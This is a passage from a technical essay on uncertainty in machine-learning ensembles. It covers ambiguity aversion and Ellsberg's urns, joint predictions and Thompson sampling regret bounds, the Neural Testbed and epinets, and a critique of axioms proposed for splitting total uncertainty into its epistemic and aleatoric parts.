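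With two classes, this problem disappears if both kinds of mistake carry the same loss, because entropy and the error rate then rise and fall together. It returns if the losses differ. A 10% risk of heart disease and a 90% risk both have an entropy of 0.325 nats, but John should wait at 10%, with an expected loss of 1, and take the treatment at 90%, with a loss of 3.

Someone making a single decision needs the average of the ensemble members' predicted probabilities and the loss from each action under each outcome. This justifies averaging the predictions, but not reducing the average to its entropy afterwards.

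Bickford Smith and colleagues also warn that $h(p)$ is subjective. It is the expected loss if $p$ is correct, and $p$ may be far from correct. If a badly trained network gives "dog" a probability of 0.95, its expected error calculated from $p$ is 5%, however often such predictions are wrong. They conclude that uncertainty alone does not reliably indicate whether to trust a model, and that this can only be established by comparing its predictions with outside data.

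### Ellsberg's urns

Everything above assumes that a sensible person minimises expected loss even when unsure of the probabilities. Some decision theorists reject that assumption, and their best-known argument is in Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961).

Ellsberg imagined two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. One has 50 of each colour, and the other has an unknown ratio. A player wins $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn has a given colour. Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on, but they preferred the known urn whether they bet on red or black. No single assignment of probabilities can explain both preferences, because if red is more likely from the known urn than from the unknown one, black must be less likely.

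He collected these answers informally, so they are not experimental data in the usual sense. He was impressed that several specialists who knew the axioms they were violating kept to their choices after reconsidering. One of them was the statistician Leonard Savage, who had written the axioms.

The known urn corresponds to an ensemble whose members all predict 0.5, and the unknown urn to one whose members' predictions range from 0 to 1. Ellsberg argued that even after people combine all their evidence into one estimate, they can still ask how much that estimate is worth. He called a situation ambiguous when they judge the estimate to be worth little, and the signs of ambiguity he listed include conflicting evidence and wide differences between people's expectations.

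### Valuing an action member by member

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, turned this attitude into a formula. For equally weighted members it is

$$V(a)=\frac1M\sum_m\varphi\big(U_m(a)\big)$$

where $U_m(a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ if member $m$ is right, and $\varphi$ is an increasing function that expresses the person's attitude to ambiguity. If $\varphi$ is a straight line, the two averages merge as in the proof above, and only $\bar p$ matters. If $\varphi$ is concave, meaning that it flattens out as it rises, any spread in the members' expected utilities lowers the value of the action. One of the situations that Klibanoff and colleagues have in mind is a manager whose experts give different probabilities that a venture will succeed. Another is a forecast from a model whose parameters are uncertain. Both are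 close to an ensemble of classifiers.

If $\varphi$ is the square root and the prize has a utility of 1, a bet on the known urn, which has a 50% chance of winning, is worth $\sqrt{0.5}=0.707$. If the unknown urn is either all red or all black, with equal probability, a bet on it is worth only $(\sqrt0+\sqrt1)/2=0.5$. Squaring converts this value back into a chance, so the ambiguous bet is as good as a known 25% chance of the prize, and a person with this $\varphi$ would swap it for a known 26% chance. The penalty is smaller when the possibilities are less extreme. If all compositions of the unknown urn are equally likely, the bet on it is as good as a known chance of about 44%.

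The same calculation can change John's decision. Utility runs from 0 for untreated disease to 1 for staying healthy without treatment. If the treatment now costs 5, its utility is 0.5.

| What the websites say | Average utility of waiting | Value of waiting with a square-root $\varphi$ |
|---|---|---|
| All say 36% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 25%, 27%, 25%, 53% and 50% | 0.64 | 0.633 |
| 36 in 100 certain of disease, the rest certain of health | 0.64 | 0.41 |

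Someone who looks only at the average waits in all three cases, because 0.64 is more than 0.5. Someone who uses the square-root $\varphi$ waits in the first two and takes the treatment in the third, so for that person disagreement matters to a single forced choice. With the real websites, the effect is tiny, because disagreement would change the decision only if the treatment's utility were between 0.633 and 0.64.

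Mutual information would not be enough for an ambiguity-averse doctor either. The two earlier ensembles that grade a disease from 0 to 3 have the same total uncertainty and the same mutual information. Suppose waiting has a utility of 1 if the disease is mild (grade 0 or 1) and 0 if it is severe. In one ensemble, half the members are certain that the disease is mild and half are certain that it is severe, so waiting is worth 0.25 on the converted scale. In the other, every member puts the chance of severe disease at one half, so waiting is worth 0.5. The doctor needs each member's expected utility for the available actions, which no general measure of disagreement provides.

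An older rule, maxmin expected utility, values each action using the ensemble member least favourable to it. Klibanoff and colleagues treat this rule as the extreme case of their smooth model, with infinite aversion to ambiguity. With the five real websites, maxmin values waiting at 0.47 because one website puts the risk at 53%, so John would take the treatment. The smooth model separates beliefs about the members from the attitude to ambiguity, so two people can share an ensemble but differ in how cautious they are. In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, Denti and Pomatto (2022) later derived the smooth model from new axioms, focusing especially on the case where a person believes that data could reveal the true probabilities, as with the coin of unknown bias.

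### The Bayesian reply

One reply is that a player who dislikes the unknown urn can remove the ambiguity by tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. If a fraction $\theta$ of the balls is red, the chance of winning is $0.5\,\theta+0.5\,(1-\theta)=0.5$, whatever $\theta$ is. Gilboa and Marinacci, who defend ambiguity aversion, grant that this works for the urn but point out that it relies on the urn's symmetry. Most real problems have no such symmetry. John, for example, cannot toss a coin to make his risk of heart disease known. They also argue that it is more rational for someone without good grounds for any one probability to admit this than to pick one arbitrarily and act on it.

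A deeper reply concerns consistency between choices. Ellsberg's other example is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People typically prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". Savage's sure-thing principle forbids this pattern of preferences. The second pair of bets adds the same prize for yellow to both bets in the first pair. If the ball is yellow, both bets in the second pair pay the same, so the choice should depend only on what happens if it is red or black, and in those cases the bets are identical to the first pair.

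The square-root $\varphi$ reproduces the pattern. Suppose the 60 balls are either all black or all yellow, with equal probability:

| Bet | Average chance of winning | Value with a square-root $\varphi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Black | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Red or yellow | 0.667 | 0.622 |
| Black or yellow | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Now suppose that a player with these preferences chooses "black or yellow", and that someone then announces whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the 60 balls are all black from 1/2 to 3/4, because this announcement is more likely if the urn has no yellow balls. Red is now worth 0.467 to her and black 0.375, so she wants to swap to red in every case where swapping makes a difference, although she preferred "black or yellow" at the start. If she foresees this, the bet is worth only 0.622 to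 her with an announcement, against 0.667 without one, and she will pay not to hear it. A player who goes by the average gives red and black a probability of 0.5 each after the announcement and has no reason to swap.

In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue against ambiguity aversion using results of this kind, which also include decisions that depend on money already spent. They regard such behaviour as absurd and extend the criticism to the smooth model. A different rule for updating beliefs could stop the player from swapping, but her beliefs would then depend on something other than the evidence. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people choose this way out of a habit from everyday life, where caution is sensible because an opponent may have rigged the odds.

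Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, answers that these results are natural trade-offs under ambiguity, not absurdities. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, gives a more specific defence, arguing that consistency over time means keeping to one's plans, and that people plan only for what they expect might happen. If the player thought at the outset that she might learn the exact colour, or nothing at all, her first choice was not a plan for hearing only "not yellow", so she breaks no plan by changing her mind when she hears it. Hill proves that if she did expect exactly that announcement, consistency restricts her beliefs to a form that doesn't produce Ellsberg's choices. On his account, she would turn down information only when it displaced other information she expected to receive. Hill proves his results for the maxmin rule and holds that the main points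 carry over to many other models.

This defence removes the contradiction, but it makes what the player may believe about the urn depend on what she expects someone to tell her later, which a Bayesian will find hard to accept. The Bayesian objection is also limited, because the inconsistency appears only when there is more than one choice. Someone who chooses once, with nothing to learn or revise afterwards, will never face the announcement. For that person a concave $\varphi$ is a preference, like a dislike of financial risk, and no amount of training data can show which $\varphi$ is right. A developer who wants a classifier to act more cautiously when its members disagree has to choose $\varphi$ as deliberately as the losses.

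## Why repeated decisions need more than the total

The proof that only the average prediction matters covered one choice, with a loss that depends on one outcome. Many systems choose repeatedly, and what they observe after one choice can improve the next. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, argue that such systems need joint predictions. A joint prediction assigns a probability to every combination of several outcomes, such as heads on both of two tosses, whereas a single prediction covers one outcome. (The term has another use. When Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, call for a "joint distribution", they mean one over inputs and labels together, which would show whether an input is of a familiar kind.)

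### Two coins

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, compare two coins. One is fair, and the player knows it. The other lands the same way every time, but the player doesn't know which way and thinks heads and tails equally likely. The prediction for one toss is 50/50 for both coins, so the total uncertainty is 0.693 nats for both. The predictions for two tosses are different:

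| Two tosses | Fair coin | Coin with a bias of 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Heads, tails | 0.25 | 0 |
| Tails, heads | 0.25 | 0 |
| Tails, tails | 0.25 | 0.5 |

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses the same tables to describe a drawing that a network labels "rabbit" or "duck" with equal probability. If people are split over the drawing, one person's label doesn't help predict the next person's. If the network merely lacks data, the second label will match the first.

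The chance of two heads depends on disagreement in a simple way. If member $m$ is right, the tosses are independent and the chance of two heads is $p_m^2$. Write $p_m=\bar p+d_m$, where the deviations $d_m$ average zero. Then

$$\frac1M\sum_m p_m^2=\bar p^2+2\bar p\,\frac1M\sum_m d_m+\frac1M\sum_m d_m^2=\bar p^2+V$$

where $V$ is the variance of the members' probabilities, the disagreement term in the variance split. For the fair coin this gives 0.25 + 0, and for the unknown coin 0.25 + 0.25.

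The formula also separates the three ensembles that give "dog" an average probability of 0.6. Suppose two people label the same photograph independently:

| Members' probabilities for "dog" | $V$ | Both labels are "dog" | Second is "dog" if the first is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Three at 0.9, two at 0.15 | 0.135 | 0.495 | 0.825 |
| Three at 1, two at 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 1 |

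The last column is the chance of two "dog" labels divided by 0.6. It shows how far the prediction should move after one "dog" label, which the 0.6 alone does not determine. The same is true of the coin of unknown bias. The next toss is 50/50 under both Beta(1, 1) and Beta(100, 100), but one more head moves the prediction to 0.667 under the first and 0.502 under the second.

A forecaster that does not keep all its old data needs joint predictions even if it is scored only on single ones. Wen and colleagues prove this for a forecaster that updates its stored parameters after each observation and then discards the observation. Its total loss on single predictions can stay within $\epsilon$ nats of the ideal only if its parameters retain all but $\epsilon$ nats of the information the past data provide about future outcomes taken together.

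Two tosses determine only the variance of the members' probabilities, but longer sequences determine more, since the chance of $k$ heads in a row is the average of $p_m^k$. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti. If the order of the outcomes in an endless sequence doesn't affect their probability, the joint predictions correspond to exactly one second-order distribution, so the two hold the same information. The advantage of joint predictions is that they concern things people can observe, unlike a coin's true bias. Anyone can toss a coin ten times and check what probability a model gave to that sequence.

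The natural score is log loss on the whole sequence. On one toss, treating the unknown coin as fair gives the same loss as the correct prediction. On ten tosses, the correct prediction gives the observed sequence a probability of 1/2, while treating the coin as fair gives it $1/2^{10}$, so the extra loss is $9\ln 2=6.24$ nats. Mittal and colleagues prove that, in general, multiplying correct single predictions increases the expected loss by the mutual information between each outcome and those before it, added up over the sequence. Here the mutual information is zero for the first toss and 0.693 nats for each of the other nine.

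### The value of trying the unknown coin

Suppose a player has ten tosses, picks either coin each time, and wants as many heads as possible. The fair coin alone yields 5 heads on average. If the player tosses the unknown coin first and it lands heads, she keeps tossing it and finishes with 10. If it lands tails, she switches to the fair coin and gets 4.5 heads on average from the remaining nine tosses. Her average is

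$$\tfrac12\times10+\tfrac12\times4.5=7.25$$

With $T$ tosses, the advantage over the fair coin is $(T-1)/4$ heads. It is zero when $T=1$, as follows from the argument about single decisions, and each further toss adds a quarter of a head.

Someone who knew from the start how the unknown coin lands would average 7.5 heads, 0.25 more than the player, who doesn't know this. The player's shortfall is usually called regret, and a good method for making repeated decisions keeps it low.

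Disagreement means there is something to learn, but learning it is not always worthwhile. A coin whose bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4 has 0.164 nats of mutual information, while a fair coin has none. There is still no reason to toss the first coin, because neither possible bias would make it better than the fair coin.

Wen and colleagues extend the two-coin example to a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice. Each of $K$ actions, or arms, pays 1 or 0. In their example, $K-1$ of the arms are fair coins, and the agent (the program that chooses) is given this information. The last arm either always pays or never does, with equal probability. The best policy is to pull that arm first and keep pulling it if it pays. An agent with only single predictions gives every arm a 50% chance of paying and so has no basis for choosing between them. It therefore needs on the order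 of $K$ pulls to find the informative arm.

With 1,000 arms and a fresh random pick each time, the agent makes 999 uninformative pulls on average before it finds the informative arm. It loses an average of a quarter of a point on each, because there is an even chance that the last arm would have given a reward of 1 instead of 0.5. That adds up to about 250 points. An agent with joint predictions for two pulls of each arm could pull the informative arm first.

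### Recommending two films

In the bandit example, the mutual information for each arm would have been enough to find the informative one. That is not true of another example from Wen and colleagues, in which a service recommends two films out of four and wants the customer to enjoy at least one. The customer belongs to one of two equally likely types, with these chances of enjoying each film:

| Film | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
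|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Films C and D have the highest averages, but a customer of either type has about a 13% chance (0.27 × 0.5) of enjoying neither. With A and B, the customer is practically certain to enjoy one. Multiplying the single predictions as if they were independent gives A and B a 75% chance of success and C and D about 85%, which wrongly ranks C and D higher.

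Joint predictions are needed whenever a reward depends on several outcomes that share an unknown cause, even when, as here, the service makes only one choice. The earlier proof does not apply because it relies on a loss that depends on a single outcome.

For two different inputs, the variance in the formula for two heads becomes a covariance, which is positive when the members that give one film a high probability also give the other a high probability, and negative when they give the other a low one. The chance that the customer enjoys both A and B is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0. If we replace B with a second film that only type 1 enjoys, the average prediction for that film is still 0.5 and its mutual information is still 0.693 nats, but the covariance is now +0.25, and half of all customers enjoy neither film. An ensemble can distinguish these two cases if we keep each member's predictions for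 all the films together, but not if we only calculate a measure of disagreement separately for each film.

### A bound on regret

These examples show that single predictions can be insufficient for good decisions. Wen and colleagues also prove that good joint predictions are enough. For one choice with a reward between 0 and 1, the expected loss from using an imperfect joint prediction is at most $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is its expected Kullback-Leibler divergence from the exact Bayesian prediction. The joint prediction must cover all the outcomes that affect the reward.

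Their result for bandits concerns Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. At each step the agent draws one possible payout probability for each arm from its current beliefs, pulls the arm with the highest draw, and updates its beliefs. Arms the agent is uncertain about sometimes get high draws, so it tries them. As its beliefs narrow, it stops trying the bad ones.

Wen and colleagues' version works with any agent that can imagine outcomes. The agent imagines $\tau$ rounds, each containing one outcome for every arm. The algorithm then draws payout probabilities that fit these imagined outcomes and pulls the arm that looks best. Suppose that at every step the agent's joint prediction for the $\tau$ rounds is, in expectation, within $\epsilon$ nats of the exact Bayesian one. Their Theorem 5.1 then bounds the regret over $T$ pulls:

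$$\text{Regret}(T)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,KT\ln K}+\frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}}\,T+\sqrt{2\epsilon}\;T$$

The square-root term is the known bound for exact Thompson sampling, and it reflects the reward unavoidably lost by trying arms out. It grows more slowly than $T$, so the loss per pull shrinks towards zero. With 10 arms and 10,000 pulls, the term is 339 points, or 0.034 per pull.

The term with $\tau$ accounts for the loss from simulating only a limited number of rounds, because even perfectly simulated outcomes leave some doubt about which arm is best. The term with $\epsilon$ accounts for the loss from errors in the joint prediction. Both terms are proportional to $T$, so they allow for a loss on every pull that doesn't shrink as the number of pulls grows.

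The bound is loose. Regret per pull cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if $K/\sqrt{2\tau}$ is below 1, which requires $\tau$ to exceed $K^2/2$. That is 50 rounds for 10 arms and 500,000 for 1,000 arms. Wen and colleagues say that predicting on the order of $K$ steps ahead is sufficient, but if $\tau$ is a fixed multiple of $K$, this term grows with $\sqrt K$ and eventually exceeds 1. Raising $\tau$ also makes it harder to keep $\epsilon$ small, because errors accumulate over longer predictions, as they did when someone mistook the unknown coin for a fair one. Actual regret may be far below the bound, so the theorem is more useful for showing how joint predictions relate to decisions than for guaranteeing how a particular system will perform.

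Its condition is also hard to check, because $\epsilon$ has to stay small after every history of pulls that the agent might see. For a related algorithm, *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) proves a bound that depends on the model only through its prediction loss on offline data, which a developer can measure before the system makes any decisions.

### The Neural Testbed

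In 2021 Osband and colleagues tested how well deep learning methods made joint predictions. They built a benchmark of artificial problems, the Neural Testbed. For each problem they generated a small neural network with random weights, which mapped points in a plane to probabilities for two classes. They used this network to label between 1 and 1,000 training points, at one of three levels of noise, and trained each method on them. Since they knew the generating network, they could calculate how far each method's predictions were from the true probabilities, both for one test point at a time and for ten points together.

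They compared seven methods. Besides a single network, an ordinary ensemble and dropout, these included:

- Bayes by Backprop, which learns a bell curve for each weight in place of a fixed value.
- A hypermodel, which generates the weights of a network from a random input.
- An ensemble with prior functions, in which each member's output includes that of its own fixed random network.
- Stochastic Langevin MCMC, which draws members by adding noise during training and would reach the exact posterior with unlimited computing time.

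| Method | Loss on one prediction | Loss on ten together |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic Langevin MCMC | 0.122 | 0.947 |

On single predictions the methods are almost tied. A single network has no members to disagree, so it can only multiply the probabilities it gives to each label, and its loss on ten predictions is roughly ten times its loss on one. Surprisingly, ordinary ensembles, dropout and Bayes by Backprop do hardly any better. Their members' disagreement evidently contains little useful information about which labels go together. Prior functions reduce the loss on ten predictions by a quarter compared with an ordinary ensemble, with most of the benefit coming when training points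 are scarce. Their fixed random networks keep the members' predictions different where there are no data to make them agree.

Osband and colleagues then tested the methods on a bandit problem with 1,000 actions, each a point in 50 dimensions, and rewards generated by a random network. They used each method to choose actions by Thompson sampling for 50,000 steps. Total regret correlated strongly with the loss on ten predictions but not significantly with the loss on one.

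The experiment found no correlation between the loss on single predictions and the quality of decisions, but a correlation would have been hard to detect. It left out Langevin MCMC, which needed too much computation, and the single-prediction losses of the other six methods ranged only from 0.128 to 0.130. The results show that methods with almost equally good single predictions can make very different decisions, but not that the quality of single predictions is unimportant.

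All the problems were artificial, and the learners resembled the networks that generated the data. To check whether the results depended on this, Osband and colleagues varied the width and activation function of the generating networks. The ranking by joint predictions changed little, while the ranking by single predictions sometimes nearly reversed.

Osband and colleagues also proposed the epinet, a small network attached to a large trained one, as a way to produce ensemble members with less computation. The epinet takes the large network's internal features and a vector of random numbers, and outputs a correction to the large network's scores. Each random vector gives a different member, and the large network has to run only once. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they found that adding an epinet hardly changed the single predictions. The joint predictions were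 better than those of an ensemble of 100 networks, although the combined model was smaller than two of those networks.

### Whether scores for joint predictions add anything

Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020) reported in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty* that the joint score was of little use in practice. They agreed that relations between predictions matter and wanted to measure how well regression models capture them. But when they scored models on random batches of test points, the joint score depended almost entirely on the quality of the individual predictions. One reason was that random points usually lie far apart, so their outcomes are nearly independent.

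They therefore replaced every model's means and variances with those of a reference model, so that only the correlations could differ, and scored the resulting predictions on batches of strongly correlated points. Dropout came last overall, although it had done well on single predictions. Ordinary ensembles came close to the top, which conflicts with their poor results on the Testbed. The two benchmarks differ in several ways (one uses regression and the other classification, for example), so neither can show how good an ensemble's joint predictions are in general.

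Wen and colleagues replied that a good joint score, unlike a good single score, guarantees good decisions. That is true, but it doesn't answer the practical complaint, because a score can be right in theory and still fail to distinguish between models on the batches people use.

A later paper by Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022), *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, largely concedes the point about random batches. It gives the example of a bag of 1,000 coins with different unknown biases. If a tester draws ten times, replacing the coin each time, the chance of drawing some coin more than once is about 4%. In the other 96% of batches, an agent that treats every coin as fair scores as well as one that learns from each toss. The problem gets worse as the number of input dimensions grows. In a simple classification problem with five dimensions, even batches of 10,000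 points did not clearly separate the best possible agent from one that always predicted 50/50.

Their remedy, dyadic sampling, picks two test inputs at random and fills a batch of ten with repeats of those two. Repeating a single input would not be enough, because an agent that treated all the coins as having the same bias would then get a perfect score. Dyadic sampling separated the methods clearly in 100 dimensions. On ten real datasets, no method was significantly better than a single network at single predictions, but the methods differed widely on joint ones. Their joint scores on these datasets had a correlation of 0.94 with their joint scores on the Testbed.

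The results on real data are limited because each image has only one label, which Osband and colleagues treat as certain. A batch that repeats an image also repeats its label. The test therefore favours methods that attribute uncertainty to ignorance, and it cannot detect when they wrongly attribute real label noise to ignorance. Detecting that error would require several independent labels per image. Wang and colleagues were right that random batches reveal little about joint predictions, but the 2022 results indicate that better-chosen batches can reveal more.

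### Predicting several steps ahead

More recent work applies the argument to transformers, the type of network behind language models. A transformer trained on many sequences can make joint predictions without an ensemble. It predicts one outcome, draws a random sample from that prediction, treats the sample as if it had been observed, and repeats the process for the next outcome. Mittal and colleagues call this multi-step inference and compare it with one-step inference, which uses only the prediction for the next outcome.

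They prove that Thompson sampling based on one-step predictions can have regret that grows in proportion to the number of pulls, because noise in the rewards never goes away. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0, and the agent has already learned that the other gives 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. One-step sampling draws an imagined reward instead of an imagined average, and 31% of such draws are below 0. So the agent chooses the worse arm 31% of the time, however much it has learned, and loses an average of 0.15 per pull. Averaging a long run of imagined rewards removes the noise and leaves only the uncertainty about the arm's average reward.

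In simulated two-armed bandits with 100 pulls, multi-step inference had up to 60% less regret. It also needed far fewer labels in a simulated labelling task. These experiments tested the transformers on the same kind of process that generated their training data, which is a favourable setting.

Imagined sequences are also useful only if they are consistent with one another. The current prediction must equal the average of the predictions that might follow the next outcome. The unknown coin meets this condition because its prediction moves from 0.5 to either 1 or 0 with equal probability. Mittal and colleagues show that several transformer designs intended to make the order of the data irrelevant do not guarantee this property. In their tests, those designs performed no better than an ordinary transformer, and sometimes worse.

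Other recent results suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. In *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025), bandit algorithms with a bonus for trying uncertain arms generally performed more consistently when the bonus depended on epistemic variance instead of total variance. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses an epistemic neural network, the class of models that includes the epinet, to train language models on people's choices between pairs of responses. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the method matched standard offline training on 200,000. But it combined a model of uncertainty about people's preferences with a new way of selecting which pairs to show them and a small change to the training signal, so the tenfold reduction in data can't be attributed to joint predictions alone.

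## Whether mutual information measures what a model does not know

Some critics accept that total uncertainty is not enough but reject the usual way of dividing it. Wimmer and colleagues have no quarrel with the mathematics of the identity. Their objection is that average entropy and mutual information do not behave as measures of noise and of ignorance should. They list what a good measure would do, as a set of axioms about second-order distributions (called beliefs from here on, for short):

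- No kind of uncertainty is ever negative.
- Epistemic uncertainty is zero when the belief is certain of one probability vector.
- Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest when the belief is uniform, meaning spread evenly over all possible probability vectors.
- Spreading a belief out while keeping its mean raises epistemic and total uncertainty. The strict version requires a rise, and the weak version only forbids a fall.
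- Shifting a belief towards even odds, with its shape unchanged, raises aleatoric and total uncertainty.
- Shifting a belief in any direction, with its shape unchanged, leaves epistemic uncertainty as it was.

Their Proposition 1 formally states the problem with total uncertainty. The entropy of the average prediction violates the strict spreading axiom, because a mean-preserving spread leaves the average prediction, and therefore the total uncertainty, unchanged. The three five-member ensembles with an average of 0.6 illustrate this, since each after the first is a mean-preserving spread of the one before.

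Wimmer and colleagues use Proposition 2 to criticise mutual information, which is not highest for the uniform belief. For the coin of unknown bias, the uniform belief has an average entropy of 0.5 nats and a mutual information of 0.193 nats. A belief that the bias is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, has an average entropy of zero and a mutual information of 0.693 nats. Wimmer and colleagues think the order should be reversed, because someone with the uniform belief supposedly knows nothing about the coin, whereas someone with the second belief knows that it always lands the same way. They conclude that mutual information measures divergence or conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

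### Two axioms that cannot both hold

The split belief is a mean-preserving spread of the uniform one. For each possible bias $\theta$, we can move a share $\theta$ of the uniform belief's weight at $\theta$ to 1 and the remaining share $1-\theta$ to 0. The moved weight has mean $\theta\times1+(1-\theta)\times0=\theta$, so each move preserves the mean. After all the moves, half the weight is at 1 and half at 0.

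The strict spreading axiom therefore requires the split belief to have more epistemic uncertainty than the uniform belief, but the axiom about uniform beliefs forbids this, so no measure can satisfy both. The same is true of total uncertainty, to which Wimmer and colleagues also apply both axioms. A measure can satisfy the weak version of spreading together with the axiom about uniform beliefs, but only if it gives the two beliefs the same value. That is unlikely to satisfy anyone who thinks the uniform belief represents more ignorance.

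The defect in Proposition 2 is therefore not peculiar to mutual information, and one of the axioms must be dropped. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Bengs and colleagues, 2023) keeps strict spreading as an option for epistemic uncertainty and drops it for total uncertainty. It still requires total uncertainty to be highest for the uniform belief. But among beliefs with no aleatoric uncertainty, it requires epistemic uncertainty to be highest for the belief split evenly over distributions that each give one label probability 1, which is also where mutual information is highest. Two of the group had worked on the 2023 paper by Wimmer and colleagues.

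### Spreading always raises mutual information

Proposition 4 of Wimmer and colleagues says that mutual information breaks the spreading axiom too. This is a mistake. To spread an ensemble without changing its mean, replace each member by a group of new members whose average is the old one. The average prediction stays the same, so the total does. Entropy is strictly concave, which means that the entropy of an average exceeds the average entropy unless everything averaged is identical. Each group therefore has a lower average entropy than the member it replaced. With the total fixed and the average entropy down, mutual information must go up. If $I_m$ is the mutual information within the group that replaces member $m$, the increase is exact:

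$$I_{\text{new}}=I_{\text{old}}+\frac1M\sum_m I_m$$

In the coin example, the group that replaces $\theta$ contains only 0s and 1s, so the group's mutual information is the entropy of a coin with bias $\theta$. This entropy averages 0.5 over the uniform belief, and adding it to the original mutual information of 0.193 gives 0.693.

The example given for Proposition 4 moves from an even split between 0.45 and 0.95 to the uniform belief. This is not a mean-preserving spread, because the mean falls from 0.7 to 0.5, and mutual information rises anyway, from 0.168 to 0.193 nats. Part of the confusion may come from the accompanying description of spreading as covering "a larger support". Going from the split belief to the uniform one also covers more values, but it moves weight inwards, which is the opposite of a spread under the formal definition.

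Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, which shares four authors with the earlier paper, prove by the same concavity argument that mutual information strictly increases with spreading. They don't mention that this contradicts Proposition 4, and the proposition's claim has continued to circulate. *Not Just How Much, But Where* lists as an advantage that its own measure satisfies the spreading axiom, which mutual information supposedly violates. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, list three violations by mutual information, including spreading, and adopt a variance measure that they say is free of all three. Only the violation about shifted beliefs separates the two measures, since both increase with spreading and both give the split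 belief a higher value than the uniform one.

### Ignorance of the next label and ignorance of the coin

The best reply to the charge that mutual information doesn't measure ignorance is to say exactly what it does measure. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) describes it as the fall in the label's entropy upon learning the true probabilities. Someone with the uniform belief who is told the coin's exact bias will usually still be unsure of the next toss, so the news is worth only 0.193 nats. Someone with the split belief who is told the bias knows the next toss for certain. (These are facts about the world only if the belief is right. The paper's condition, higher-order calibration, is that the predicted distribution over probability vectors matches the real one among inputs that get the same prediction.)

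The critics have a different quantity in mind, namely how much there is to find out about the coin. That can be calculated as well, by asking how much a run of tosses, taken together, would reveal about the bias. For the split belief the answer is 0.693 nats however long the run, because the first toss settles everything. For the uniform belief it keeps growing:

| Number of tosses | Uniform belief | Even split between 0 and 1 |
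|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.193 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.330 | 0.693 |
| 4 | 0.522 | 0.693 |
| 6 | 0.660 | 0.693 |
| 7 | 0.716 | 0.693 |

From the seventh toss on, mutual information is higher under the uniform belief, and it grows without limit as tosses are added. The intuition behind Proposition 2 therefore holds for long sequences but not for a single label, which is what mutual information in its usual form concerns. Calling it "epistemic uncertainty" without specifying what the uncertainty is about invites the objection.

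Average entropy has a similar problem as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Under the uniform belief it is 0.5 nats, while the coin's real entropy could be anything from 0 to 0.693 nats. Wimmer and colleagues point out that the estimate does not bound the true entropy and that it depends on what the model has yet to learn. They also argue that before any data arrive, an ideal measure would put both total and epistemic uncertainty at their common maximum. The difference between them would then be zero even if the coin is noisy, so epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty could not add up to the total. In their view, this difference is at best a lower bound on the real noise.

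Sale and colleagues defend adding aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to get the total by interpreting all three in terms of loss. The total is the expected loss of the best prediction, the aleatoric part is the loss that would remain on average if the true probabilities became known, and the epistemic part is the difference, so the terms add up by definition. This seems a good answer, but "aleatoric uncertainty" then means the noise predicted by the model, which may differ from the actual noise.

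### Shifting a belief

Of the axioms, mutual information clearly fails the one about shifts. Wimmer and colleagues compare a belief spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 with one spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85. Both are 0.4 wide, but they report mutual informations of 0.04 and 0.08 bits. The second figure is too high. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, get 0.027 and 0.030 nats, which is 0.039 and 0.043 bits. These values still violate the axiom, but they differ by only about 0.004 bits in this example.

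For the same gap between members, mutual information is much larger when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. Two members that give "dog" probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 have a mutual information of 0.005 nats, while two at 0 and 0.1 have 0.036, about seven times as much. Whether this is a fault depends on what the gap means to the user. A single "dog" label would refute the member at 0 but would barely help to choose between 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who cares about rare events would want the measure to reflect this difference.

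### Replacing entropy with variance

Sale and colleagues replace entropy by variance, one class at a time. Each class becomes a yes-or-no question, and the three measures are sums over classes:

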